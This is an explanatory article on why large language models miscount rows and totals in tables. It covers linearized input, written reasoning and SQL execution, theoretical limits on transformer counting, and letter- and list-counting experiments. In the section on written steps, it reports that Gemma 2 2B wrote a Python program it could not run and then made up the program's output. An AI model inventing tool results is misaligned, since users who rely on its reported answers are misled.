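# Why Language Models Miscount Tables and How Executed Programs Help

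## Tables, questions and three ways to answer

Table question answering is the task of answering a question in ordinary language from the contents of a table, such as a league record or a company's accounts. People increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for this task. These models describe a table fluently and explain what its columns mean, but they often give a wrong number when asked how many rows meet a condition or what part of a column adds up to. In *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) divide the questions into retrieval questions, which need only the right cells, and reasoning questions, such as counts and totals, which need a further inference from those cells.

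### One table, several questions

Consider six matches of an imaginary football club.

| Opponent | Venue | Result | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | home | win | 21,400 |
| Hull | away | loss | 18,900 |
| Derby | home | draw | 24,100 |
| Stoke | home | win | 19,700 |
| Luton | away | win | 10,200 |
| Cardiff | home | loss | 22,600 |

"What was the attendance against Stoke?" requires a conditional lookup, which finds the rows that meet a condition and reads a cell from them. The answer is 19,700. "How many home matches did the club win?" requires a count of the rows that are both home matches and wins. Those are Leeds and Stoke, so the answer is 2. "Which home match had the largest crowd?" requires an argmax, the item with the largest value, so the answer is Derby rather than its attendance of 24,100. The four home attendances sum to 87,800 and average 21,950. Computing one value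 from many rows, such as a count, sum, average or maximum, is called aggregation.

These operations differ in how easily a small mistake changes the answer. The lookup depends on one row, so a reader who misreads the other five attendances still gets it right. The count depends on all six rows, including the four that do not qualify, so a reader who mistakes the Luton match for a home match gets 3. A sum is even more sensitive, since one wrong digit in a relevant cell makes it wrong. An argmax can still be correct after the same mistake, because Derby ranks first even if Cardiff's 22,600 is misread as 22,000.

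By contrast, checking the claim "The team avoided defeat against Derby" takes one cell, "draw", and the knowledge that a draw is not a defeat. *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls this linguistic reasoning and distinguishes it from symbolic reasoning, which includes filtering and counting. Many ordinary questions need both. For example, to find how many home matches the team avoided defeat in, one has to include both wins and draws, then count the rows, which gives 3.

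### From a grid to a line of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, groups of digits and punctuation marks. The software replaces each token with an integer, and the sequence of integers is the model's only input, as *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) points out. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the sequence through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every token draw information from earlier tokens, giving more weight to some than to others. The "win" in the Stoke row can pick up that the match was at home this way. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one output token. The software adds this token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so a longer answer takes more forward passes. A longer table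 gives attention more tokens to compare but adds no layers.

Before any of this can happen, the grid has to become a sequence. A linearized table is the table as one sequence of text, usually row by row. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) lists JSON, HTML and LaTeX among the possible formats and names Markdown, which puts vertical bars between cells, as the most common. With an arrow for each line break, the match table begins like this:

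```
opponent | venue | result | attendance ↵ Leeds | home | win | 21,400 ↵ Hull | away | loss | 18,900 ↵ ...
```

Real inputs are much longer. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, drew 500 samples from WikiTableQuestions, a widely used set of test questions about Wikipedia tables, and found that they averaged 1,012 tokens.

The conversion preserves every cell and keeps cells in the same row close together, but it separates cells in the same column. In the general form given by *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), a table with *m* columns and *n* rows becomes the *m* headers followed by the rows in order, *m*(*n* + 1) entries in all. The match table has 28. The header "result" is the third entry and Cardiff's "loss" is the twenty-seventh, with 23 other entries between them and more tokens than that,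 since a number such as 22,600 may take several. In a table with forty columns, each cell is forty entries away from the one below it. Linearization also adds an order that the table never had. *Table as a Modality for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the content of a table does not depend on the order of its rows or columns. Swapping the rows for Hull and Stoke changes no fact about the season, but the model receives a different sequence.

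Lo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When 2D Tasks Meet 1D Serialization*, write that serialization makes the alignment of a column implicit rather than explicit. It can still be recovered, but only from the position of each entry and the marks between entries. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, used conditional lookups to test whether this hurts in practice. They gave three small models tables of 256 cells, in shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns, and presented each table both row by row and column by column. On the tallest tables, the models scored 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row-by-row text. On the widest, they scored 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column text that put each header beside its values.

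The wrong answers followed the same pattern. When one of the models, Qwen Coder 3B, read the widest tables row by row, it usually found the right record but picked the wrong field. Its answer came from the correct row in 69% of prompts but from the correct column in only 4%.

All three models have only a few billion parameters, and the weakness may not carry over to stronger ones. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model at the time, on tables written as comma-separated text with the correct answers in one of the columns. The model had to find that column among as many as 60 others and copy from it. It scored at or near the maximum at most widths, and its scores did not trend downward as the tables widened. Linearization is therefore an obstacle for small models on wide tables, but it cannot fully explain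 why a strong model miscounts. A model that reads every cell of the venue and result columns correctly still has to combine them into a number.

### Three ways to answer

How that combining happens depends on the form of the answer. Take the question about home wins again.

In direct answering, the model outputs "2" without writing any steps first. Since the answer is a single token, the model has to compute it in one forward pass. In that pass, it must connect "home" with the venue column and "win" with the result column, check both conditions in six rows, and turn the number of matching rows into the right digit. The output doesn't show which rows the model counted. If the table had 600 rows, the same layers would have to check a hundred times as many.

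In written reasoning, also called chain of thought or thinking, the model writes intermediate steps in prose before it answers. For the match table, it might write that Leeds was a home win, so the count is 1; Hull was away, so the count stays at 1; Derby was a draw, so it stays at 1 again; Stoke brings it to 2; and neither Luton nor Cardiff adds to it. The model generates each token in its own forward pass and can use the earlier tokens through attention. Because the running total is in the text, the model only has to look up one row and update one number at a time. It still does all the reading and counting itself, though, and each additional row is another chance to copy the wrong cell or leave something out.

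In a program-based method, the model writes a program and the answer comes from executing it on the table. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, one line is enough:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM matches WHERE venue = 'home' AND result = 'win';
```

The model's work ends once it has written the query. The executor, here a database engine and in other systems a Python interpreter, goes through the rows, tests the two conditions in each, counts the matches and returns 2. It works on the stored table and fetches columns by name, so distances in the linearized text don't matter at this stage. It would process 600 rows or six million in the same way. Ma and colleagues recommend SQL or a similar tool for exact retrieval wherever possible, though they ran no SQL in their own experiments.

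| Step | Direct answering | Written reasoning | Program-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what "home win" means in this table | model | model | model |
| Test each row | model, within one forward pass | model, in written steps | executor |
| Keep the count | model, within one forward pass | model, in its own text | executor |
| Produce the 2 | model | model | executor |

The first row of the comparison is the same in every column. An executor runs the program exactly as written and does not check whether it fits the question. If the model had written 'Win' with a capital letter, a case-sensitive database would have returned 0 without an error message. For the question about avoiding defeat, the model has to recognise that the condition must include draws. Program-based systems differ in how much they help the model, for instance by sending back error messages so that it can try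 again, but the model still has to interpret the question.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Research on miscounting uses several kinds of evidence, which support different conclusions. Proofs support the most general ones. A proof starts from a mathematical description of a transformer, including its number of layers and numerical precision, and derives what such a transformer can or cannot compute. An impossibility result holds for every model that fits the description, however it was trained, and may concern inputs far longer than six rows. A proof that a model can count correctly with some setting of its parameters doesn't establish whether training would ever find that setting.

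Controlled tests use actual models. The experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed, so a difference in accuracy can be traced to that change. Ma and colleagues, for example, presented the same cells and the same question in two orders. The drawback is that the material is artificial. Their tables contained random strings, while a table of football results gives a model many more clues about which column is which.

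To find out what happens between input and output, researchers measure the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. They often use a linear probe, a linear model trained to estimate a quantity, such as a count, from those activations. In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used probes of the form *ẑ* = *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the activation at one token and *ẑ* is the estimated row or column number. Training adjusts only *W* and *b*, so the language model itself stays unchanged.

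A successful probe shows that a model contains information in a form that is easy to read out, but not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues could read the number of characters so far in a line of text from Claude 3.5 Haiku almost perfectly (an *R*² of 0.985, where 1 is a perfect fit), but they warned that the model need not store the count along a single line, as the probe does. When they replaced the activations for one count with those for another, the model changed its decision about where to break the line of text. Such interventions come much closer to establishing a cause. They matter for counting because a model can fail even when it contains the information it needs. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) traces one such failure to how the model routes information internally.

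Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers, measure how often a system succeeds on more natural material. The usual score for tables is denotation accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer matches the reference answer. A strict comparison treats "Jan 1" and "01-01" as different answers, and Zhou and colleagues note that research groups clean up such differences by different rules. They also warn that popular test sets such as WikiTableQuestions may be in training data, which would inflate the scores. Another limit is that denotation accuracy ignores how the system reached its answer. The club played two away matches, so a query that counts away matches earns full marks on the question about home wins, whose answer is also 2. A program that gets the right answer for the wrong reason is called a spurious program.

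A direct comparison gives the same model the same questions and changes only how it answers. *TabTracer* (2026) reports that on WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 60.0% with direct answering and 79.8% with written reasoning, while Qwen3-32B rose only from 78.6% to 80.5%. These scores show that a method helps and how much the benefit depends on the model, but not which step went wrong when a model failed.

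In *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for data referencing errors, in which a model cites the wrong cell, column or row, or skips a row, while reasoning over a table. A second model checked the responses, and manual inspection put its accuracy at 92.67%. On WikiTableQuestions, 14% of the responses from Qwen3-8B contained at least one such error. Of those flawed responses, 47% still ended in the correct answer, so denotation accuracy, which scores only the final answer, would have missed their errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that when a response miscites a cell and gets the answer wrong, the miscited cell did not necessarily cause the wrong answer.

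## What proofs say a transformer can count

Attention computes an average, so most of the theory of counting in transformers concerns how a model can recover a total from that average, and how the resources this requires grow with the length of the input.

### An average in place of a total

Attention gives each token a relevance score. Softmax then turns the scores into weights, so a token with score *s*ᵢ receives the weight exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ), where the sum runs over all the tokens. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the tokens' vectors.

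Suppose that earlier layers have marked each row of the match table with 1 if it is a home win and 0 if it isn't. Attention that weights the six marks equally gives their average, (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1/3, which is the count of 2 divided by the number of rows. Pasting the table in twice would give 4 home wins in 12 rows, but the average would still be 1/3. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) uses this doubling argument to show that a transformer without information about token positions can compute proportions but cannot count in inputs of varying length. A model with position information can work out the length and multiply the average by it to get the count.

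Putting all the weight on the matching rows makes things worse, because the average of two 1s and the average of two hundred 1s are both 1. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, found this effect in an early experiment. They trained a one-layer transformer to count coloured cells in grids of up to 6 by 6, and it got only 32% of the 6-by-6 grids right. They then removed layer normalization, which rescales each vector, and softmax, so that attention could add instead of average. The modified model made no errors, even on grids of 100 by 100. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows that limited precision can lead softmax to the same problem. In the transformers it analyses, small weights round to zero on very long inputs, which leaves a plain average over the top-scoring tokens.

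The model's number format also limits how precisely it can store the fraction. If a model stores the fraction for a 600-row table as one number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the 150 counts from 150 to 299 become fractions between 0.25 and 0.5. That range has only 128 bfloat16 values, so some neighbouring counts must share one. For example, 153/600 and 154/600 both round to 0.255859375, and no later layer can distinguish them. Real models spread information over many dimensions, so two counts that coincide in one number may still differ in another, but whole vectors can also coincide. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that at finite precision a transformer cannot distinguish certain prompts once they are long enough, assuming that information about position fades with distance.

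### Why the best-known limits leave room for counting

Theorists often compare transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. Circuits in the class TC⁰ have a fixed depth, however long the input is, and can use majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC⁰, provided its precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

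Counting is in this class. A majority gate can test whether at least 200 of 600 rows match if the designer adds 201 constant 1s to its inputs. Six hundred such gates in parallel, one for each threshold, determine the exact count at a small fixed depth.

A transformer's ability to count depends heavily on its numerical precision. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over its input if the number of bits stays constant as inputs grow. It then falls into a smaller class, AC⁰, which provably cannot compute majority. With enough precision, limited depth alone does not explain miscounting. Any explanation has to involve size, such as the number of dimensions or the magnitude of the parameters.

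### Counting one value

Yehudai and colleagues study how large a transformer must be to count how often the last token of a sequence occurs in that sequence. The sequence has length *n*, *m* is the vocabulary size (the number of different tokens), and *d* is the embedding dimension (the number of entries in each token's vector).

Their first construction builds a histogram and needs *d* to be at least *m* so that every token can have its own coordinate. In the result column of the match table, "win" could be (1, 0, 0), "loss" (0, 1, 0) and "draw" (0, 0, 1). Equal attention to all six results gives (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and multiplying by 6 gives the counts 3, 2 and 1. The feed-forward block, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately, then selects the coordinate for the token being counted. In the version the paper proves for a single attention head, *d* must exceed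 2*m* because half of the coordinates hold the histogram and the other half hold the token to look up.

When there are more distinct tokens (*m*) than dimensions (*d*), their vectors cannot all be at right angles, so each token affects the counts of others. If *m* is at least 2*d*, some pair of unit vectors must overlap by at least 1/√(2*d* − 1). Yehudai and colleagues fill half of a sequence of length *n* with one token of such a pair and half with the other. The histogram count for a token then includes its *n*/2 real occurrences plus a spurious (*n*/2)/√(2*d* − 1). At *n* = *d*, the error is at least 0.25√*n*. With 64 dimensions and a sequence of 64 tokens, the error is nearly 3 on a true count of 32.

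Their second construction, CountAttend, works for any *d* and *m*. The last token attends only to its own copies, all with equal weight. If there are 7 copies, each has weight 1/7. A marker on the last position lets the model read that weight, and the feed-forward block turns 1/7 into 7.

The hard step is inverting the attention weight to recover the count. The weights for counts of 1 and 2 differ by 0.5, while those for 299 and 300 differ by about 0.00001, yet the output must change by 1 in both cases. A simple feed-forward block approximates the curve 1/*x* with straight segments, and each neuron can add only one or two bends. Approximating the curve closely enough to round correctly takes a number of bends proportional to *n*, so the block must get wider as inputs get longer. Deeper networks can use fewer neurons, but their depth must then grow with log *n*. The attention scores must also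 grow with log *n* to keep other tokens from diluting the weight, and such large scores may be hard to train at 8 or 16 bits.

For a table of 600 rows, the paper's construction needs 4*n* neurons, or 2,400, which is fewer than a layer of a large language model contains. The proof shows that no model of fixed size can invert the weight this way at every length, so it matters most for very long inputs.

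A further result applies to networks of any depth. It concerns the Lipschitz constant *K*, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. Take the two tokens whose vectors are closest together, at a distance ε. A sequence with *n* copies of the first has a count of *n*. Replacing half of them with the second token halves the count, although the input has moved only ε√(*n*/2). A network that gets both right therefore needs *K* ≥ √(*n*/2)/ε. If no vector is longer than *R*, then ε is at most 2*R*/(*m*^(1/*d*) − 1), which gives

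*K* ≥ √(*n*/2) · (*m*^(1/*d*) − 1) / (2*R*).

At a fixed *d*, *m*^(1/*d*) grows with *m*, so a larger vocabulary makes the requirement stricter. This growth is extremely slow in a model with thousands of dimensions. For 100,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, *m*^(1/*d*) is about 1.003. The requirement still grows with √*n*, because two vectors no longer than *R* are at most 2*R* apart. A longer input therefore requires a network that amplifies small differences more strongly.

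### Finding the most frequent value

"Which result was the most common?" requires a count for every value in the column and then a maximum over the counts. In SQL this is a grouped count followed by a sort:

```sql
SELECT result, COUNT(*) FROM matches GROUP BY result ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Yehudai and colleagues study a closely related problem, in which the model has to output the count of the most frequent token. They prove that a one-layer transformer, however large its feed-forward block, can do this only if *d* · *h* · *p* is at least of order min(*m*, *n*), where *d* is now the dimension of each attention head, *h* the number of heads and *p* the number of bits of precision.

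The proof uses a result about communication. Alice and Bob each have a list of *n* yes-or-no entries, and they want to know whether both lists have a yes at the same position. In the worst case, they must exchange at least *n* bits to find out. They can encode their lists as tokens. Each position has its own token, which both of them use for a yes there. For each no, they use a token that appears nowhere else. In the combined sequence, the most frequent token occurs twice if the lists share a yes and once if they don't.

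If a one-layer transformer could find that count, Alice and Bob could run it together. They would first exchange their parts of the softmax denominator, which takes a few numbers per head. Alice would then send her part of the weighted average, which is *d* numbers of *p* bits for each of the *h* heads, and Bob would finish the calculation. Their question requires *n* bits of communication, so *d* · *h* · *p* must be at least of order *n*. The feed-forward block doesn't affect this bound because Bob can run it without further messages.

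The bound matters little for a typical table in a large model. A model whose heads have 4,096 dimensions in total, at 16 bits, passes 65,536 bits through one attention layer. Leaving aside the constant factor in the bound, a column would need tens of thousands of different values to exceed that. The proof also covers only one layer. Two layers are enough when *d* is at least *m*, because the first counts each token and the second picks out the maximum. Yehudai and colleagues conjecture that the one-layer impossibility extends to deeper models. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a communication bound for several layers, but for a different task, in which the model applies functions one after another.

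To test whether dimension matters in practice, Yehudai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from scratch, with *d* between 8 and 128, on sequences in which each token occurred ten times on average. For each *d*, they recorded the vocabulary size at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold rose roughly linearly with *d*, both for counting one token and for counting the most frequent token. They also asked Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, to count one token and answer with a single number. Its average error grew with the number of different tokens. The error was smaller on sequences of the same length with only two different tokens, so length alone does not explain the increase. The trend fits the theory, but the test did not show a threshold at *d* = *m*, and other causes could produce the same pattern.

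### Comparing counts without recovering them

The model can answer some questions about counts without undoing the averaging. For example, the club won 3 matches and lost 2. The difference between the two fractions, 3/6 − 2/6, is positive because 3 − 2 is, so the model can determine that there were more wins than losses without computing either count.

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can express any yes-or-no property that combines polynomial inequalities between token counts, even without information about positions. One such property is whether the number of wins times the number of home matches exceeds 10.

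To multiply two counts, the construction averages twice. One attention layer computes the share of wins. The construction then keeps this value at each "home" token and sets it to zero at every other token, so a second average gives the share of wins times the share of "home" tokens. An end marker, which occurs once, supplies the constant needed to compare the product with 10. A polynomial of degree *k* needs at most *k* attention layers.

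These results are compatible with those of Yehudai and colleagues. Sälzer and colleagues fix the set of tokens in advance and give each its own coordinate, so the tokens don't interfere with each other. Their transformers also output only yes or no. One can test whether a count is exactly 3 by checking that it is more than 2 and less than 4, but the theorem does not provide a single transformer that outputs the correct count for inputs of every length.

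Sälzer and colleagues trained small transformers on these tasks, using strings of the letters *a* and *b* up to 500 letters long. The models had to decide whether the number of *b*s was at most the *k*-th power of the number of *a*s, for *k* from 1 to 5. Accuracy was at least 99% on new strings of the same lengths and at least 94% on strings of 501 to 1,000 letters. But comparing two counts tolerates errors that exact counting does not. A model that miscounts 310 *a*s as 305 will still correctly judge that they outnumber 200 *b*s.

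### What it costs to keep one exact count

In many table questions, the vocabulary need not be an obstacle, because only two symbols remain once earlier layers have marked each row as matching or not. Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) study this two-symbol case in *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, where the tokens to count are the spaces in a sentence. Their model has a single attention layer with one head and no feed-forward block. A final read-out vector turns the attention output into a number, which they round to the nearest integer.

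Without softmax, every space adds the same vector to the output, and the model counts exactly with parameters that do not have to grow with the maximum length *L*. With softmax, each additional space changes the output less than the previous one. The input ends in a boundary token, whose weight is γ times that of a space. If the input contains *n* spaces and no letters, the spaces receive *n*/(*n* + γ) of the attention, and a read-out that multiplies by γ predicts γ*n*/(*n* + γ).

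When γ is 600, this formula gives 300 for an input of 600 spaces. When γ is 720,000, it gives 599.5004, which rounds to 600. In general, γ must grow in proportion to *L*², and the read-out must magnify the attention output by a factor of the same order. Two vectors share this magnification, so the length of each must grow in proportion to *L*.

Layer normalization changes the cost. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and rescales the vector to a fixed length. In the learned version, the model then multiplies each entry by a trained gain and adds a trained bias. For softmax attention at a fixed dimension, Shaffy and colleagues derive these rates:

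| Normalization | How the largest trainable vector must grow |
|---|---|
| none | *L* |
| before attention, learned | *L* |
| after attention, not learned | *L*^(3/2) |
| after attention, learned | *L*^(3/4) |
| before attention, not learned | no size suffices beyond a length of order e^√*d* |

The slowest growth occurs with normalization after attention. This is surprising because normalization discards the vector's length, which carried the count, but the vector's angle still encodes it. The output moves along a circular arc that stays nearly straight for longer than the softmax curve does, so it needs to be magnified by only *L*^(3/2). The learned gain and the read-out each contribute a factor of *L*^(3/4).

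The cap in the last row of the table arises because normalizing the tokens before attention limits how much their attention scores can differ. The cap is on the order of 55 tokens for *d* = 16, but more than 10²⁷ for *d* = 4,096. A learned gain removes it, as do learned projections like those ordinary transformers use to compute attention scores.

Shaffy and colleagues also replace the single number with a classifier, which has a separate output vector for each possible count and picks the count with the highest score. This is closer to the last step of a language model, which scores every token in its vocabulary. The parameters can then stay bounded, because the classifier only has to tell neighbouring counts apart and the distances between them need not be equal. But the storage it needs grows with *L*, and its margins shrink. In trained classifiers, the smallest gap between the best and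 second-best scores fell from about 10⁻³ at *L* = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at *L* = 1,000.

### How written steps get around a fixed number of layers

A person might count matches by keeping a running total and adding 1 at each matching row. A transformer using this method in a single forward pass would soon run out of layers. Ouellette and colleagues point out that *N* layers can carry out at most *N* operations in sequence, so a counter that advances one step per layer cannot get far beyond *N*.

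Written reasoning adds steps to a transformer's computation, because writing *T* tokens takes *T* forward passes in sequence, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task*. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with logarithmic precision is still within TC⁰ when the number of steps is proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the input length. They also report that when the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in *n*, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps strictly increases computational power.

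For some tasks, these steps are probably necessary. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) states that, under a widely believed conjecture, a number of steps proportional to *n* lets a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰, such as working out the final order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements. In experiments by He and colleagues, small transformers trained to write down the order after each rearrangement solved every length tested, up to 128 rearrangements, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased the written steps.

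The order of the rows doesn't matter when counting, so a circuit can add up different parts of the table in parallel. Counting therefore stays within TC⁰, and the theory of depth gives no proof that it requires written steps. In practice, written steps still seem to help with problems in this class. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that transformers need them for many problems in TC⁰, including parity (whether a count is odd or even).

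In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation based on how much information must travel between tokens. Their simplified model of a transformer splits the input in two. The second part receives a limited number of bits summarizing the first part, and has direct access to a limited number of the first part's tokens. Looking up one entry requires access to a single token. Deciding whether most rows match requires a number of bits that grows with log *n*, and Schnabel and colleagues prove that no constant number suffices. For example, if the split falls after row 300 of a table, the first part could contain anywhere from 0 to 300 matches, and encoding that count takes 9 bits.

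A model's activations can hold far more than nine bits, so the explanation depends on the hypothesis that trained models reliably pass on only a small, roughly constant amount of information. If so, written steps would help because each one needs little information. Schnabel and colleagues prove that with enough written steps, 2 bits and 3 tokens at a time are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve, although the number of steps may be impractically large. Counting needs only one short step per row, and the model can read the running total from its own text instead of recovering it from an average.

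The proofs assume that the model carries out each step correctly. If a model handled each row correctly 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get through 600 rows without a mistake only 55% of the time. When Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to count in writing, it sometimes made a mistake in a step and sometimes skipped the steps. On one list of 20 numbers, it inserted an extra 2 and counted seven 2s instead of six. On longer lists, it often wrote a Python program and then made up the output, because it could not run the program. In one case it reported 10 when the answer was 11.

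### From existence proofs to trained models

With every trainable vector limited to a length of 3,000, Shaffy and colleagues' construction with learned normalization after attention is guaranteed to count correctly up to at least 86,535 tokens, but the trained models reached only 10,000. When they used gradient descent, the standard training method for language models, to train the version without normalization, most models came close to correct rounding but didn't reach it. The vectors grew long enough early on, but γ lagged far behind.

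The gap is wider for finding the most frequent token. Yehudai and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on sequences of 50 tokens, with 16 different tokens in all. 64 dimensions are enough for the histogram, but models with up to that many still did barely better than guessing. Even a model that counts well at its training lengths may fail on longer inputs. Shaffy and colleagues suggest that its parameters, which stop growing when training ends, may be too small for the greater length, but they have shown this only for a single attention layer.

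The impossibility proofs are also limited because they concern worst cases. A task counts as impossible if every small circuit of fixed depth gets at least one input wrong, and that input can differ between circuits. He and colleagues note that a model without written steps may still succeed on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. The error of order √*n* in the histogram arises when two tokens with unusually similar vectors fill the sequence, and the bound for the most frequent token comes from sequences in which almost every token is different. A results column with three possible values resembles neither case. A model that miscounts home wins in a 40-row table is well within the sizes for which correct constructions exist, so the cause must be what the model learned or how it read the rows.

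## Counting tests on lists and long texts

To test whether models miscount even without a table, researchers give them plain strings and lists, which have no grid to linearize or columns to match. In the earliest of these tests, models had to count letters.

### Letters inside tokens

In 2024, chatbots were well known for miscounting the letter *r* in "strawberry". One likely cause was tokenization. A model receives "str" as a single token, and the token's number doesn't indicate that it contains an *r*. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, tested this explanation on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model of the time. They generated strings of 10 to 40 letters, all *a* or *b*, and asked the model to count one of the two letters. In a plain string, the tokenizer merges two to four letters into one token. Spaces or commas between the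 letters keep them in separate tokens, although a letter may still merge with the adjacent space or comma. Quotation marks around each letter give it its own token.

The model either answered directly or updated a written count letter by letter. These are its scores for counting *a* in strings of 30 to 40 letters, with 1,000 strings per format:

| Format | Direct answering | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
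| plain string | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| spaces between letters | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| commas and spaces | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| each letter in quotation marks | 7.9% | 56.1% |

Giving each letter its own token barely improved direct answers, so tokenization was not the only obstacle. Written steps helped only when the letters had separate tokens. On plain strings, every wrong answer was too low, as expected if the model missed letters inside longer tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with written steps but showed a similar effect, scoring 50.6% on plain strings and 91.4% with commas. This problem is rare in questions about table rows, because marks separate the cells and rows.

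### A list of identical items

The simplest list to count repeats a single item, such as *a, a, a*. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, gave such lists to 205 models without tools, starting with one item and adding one at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact number more often than not. This definition allows for isolated errors, which are common. In 284 of 296 runs, the model counted a longer list correctly after its first error.

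The test allowed for lists of up to 3,000 items, but no model came close. Some runs ended because the model used up its output allowance. In all the others the model lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. The median for models released in 2023 was 35, against 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window, the amount of text a model accepts, grew about 80-fold. Newer models did not always count further than their predecessors:

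| Model | Counting capacity |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 618 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 158 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 352 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 317 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 94 |

Repeated runs of the same model can differ by 20 to 30%, so small differences between models mean little.

Accuracy drops suddenly at the limit. Claude Fable 5 was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items, but at most 20% of the time at 345. If the model had a small, constant chance of a slip at each item, its accuracy would decline gradually. The wrong answers also follow patterns. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a number exactly 100 too low in 32 of 47 errors, so the last two digits were still correct.

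The items are all the same, so the test doesn't require knowledge, an understanding of meaning, or choosing which items to count. It also uses only one letter and one separator, which avoids the large vocabularies that make counting hard in some of the proofs. Dai and Fan asked seven model configurations to answer in words instead of digits, to check whether models fail only when they write out the number. The limit did not consistently rise or fall.

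The choice of symbols affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§). This change would not affect a counter that worked on abstract items. Even so, when Dai and Fan tried 11 formats on 16 models, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between formats accounted for 6%.

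Reasoning did not help on the whole. Among 77 models tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning typically used over 200 times as many output tokens. Dai and Fan attribute this to the items being identical, so that a model's written notes cannot refer to a particular one. A model that has written "40 so far" cannot tell which *a* was the fortieth.

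They also trained linear probes on six models with public parameters. Below each model's limit, a probe on the early layers gave the exact count, after rounding, in 69 to 96% of cases. Beyond the limit, no probe at any layer they examined could read the exact count. In five of the six models, the early-layer estimate still rose with the true count, at 30 to 50% of its previous rate, while the last-layer estimate fell. These rates come from probes fitted below the limit and extrapolated beyond it, so they could miss a count that the model encodes differently there.

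The results from six models suggest that some information about the count remains when counting fails, but the later layers do not turn it into an exact answer. An earlier version of the work, Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), made a stronger claim. It reported that the linear signal in one model, Gemma 3 27B, disappeared at the point where counting failed, and concluded that models count with a finite supply of internal states, as people count on their fingers, and fail when it runs out.

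### Counting further than in training

Dai and Fan could not control their models' training data, so their test cannot show whether the limits reflect the counts in that data. Chang and Bisk (2025), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, trained small models from scratch on sequences of up to 50 items and tested them on sequences of up to 100.

A model might fail such a test at 73 because it has never seen 73 items or because it has never had to output the number 73. The test has to separate these causes, so Chang and Bisk began each sequence with a starting number. After a 30, for example, the model had to label the next items 31, 32, 33 and so on. It could learn the numbers up to 100 this way without ever seeing more than 50 items in a sequence. For the transformers, Chang and Bisk also varied the position numbers so that the later positions in a long test sequence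 would not be new to the model.

In a second task, called selective counting, the sequence mixed ten kinds of token, and at each token the model had to output how many times that kind had occurred so far. No kind occurred more than ten times, even in the tests, so the tests differed from training only in sequence length. The table gives accuracy on the parts of the test sequences beyond the training length. All the models have four layers, and each score is the best of five training runs.

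| Architecture | Counting past 50 | Selective counting |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, rotary positions | 98.9% | 52.5% |
| Transformer, learned positions | 51.9% | 100% |
| Transformer, no position information | 46.1% | 100% |
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 85.3% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| S4 | 100% | 72.9% |
| Mamba | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| RWKV-v6 | 93.8% | 100% |

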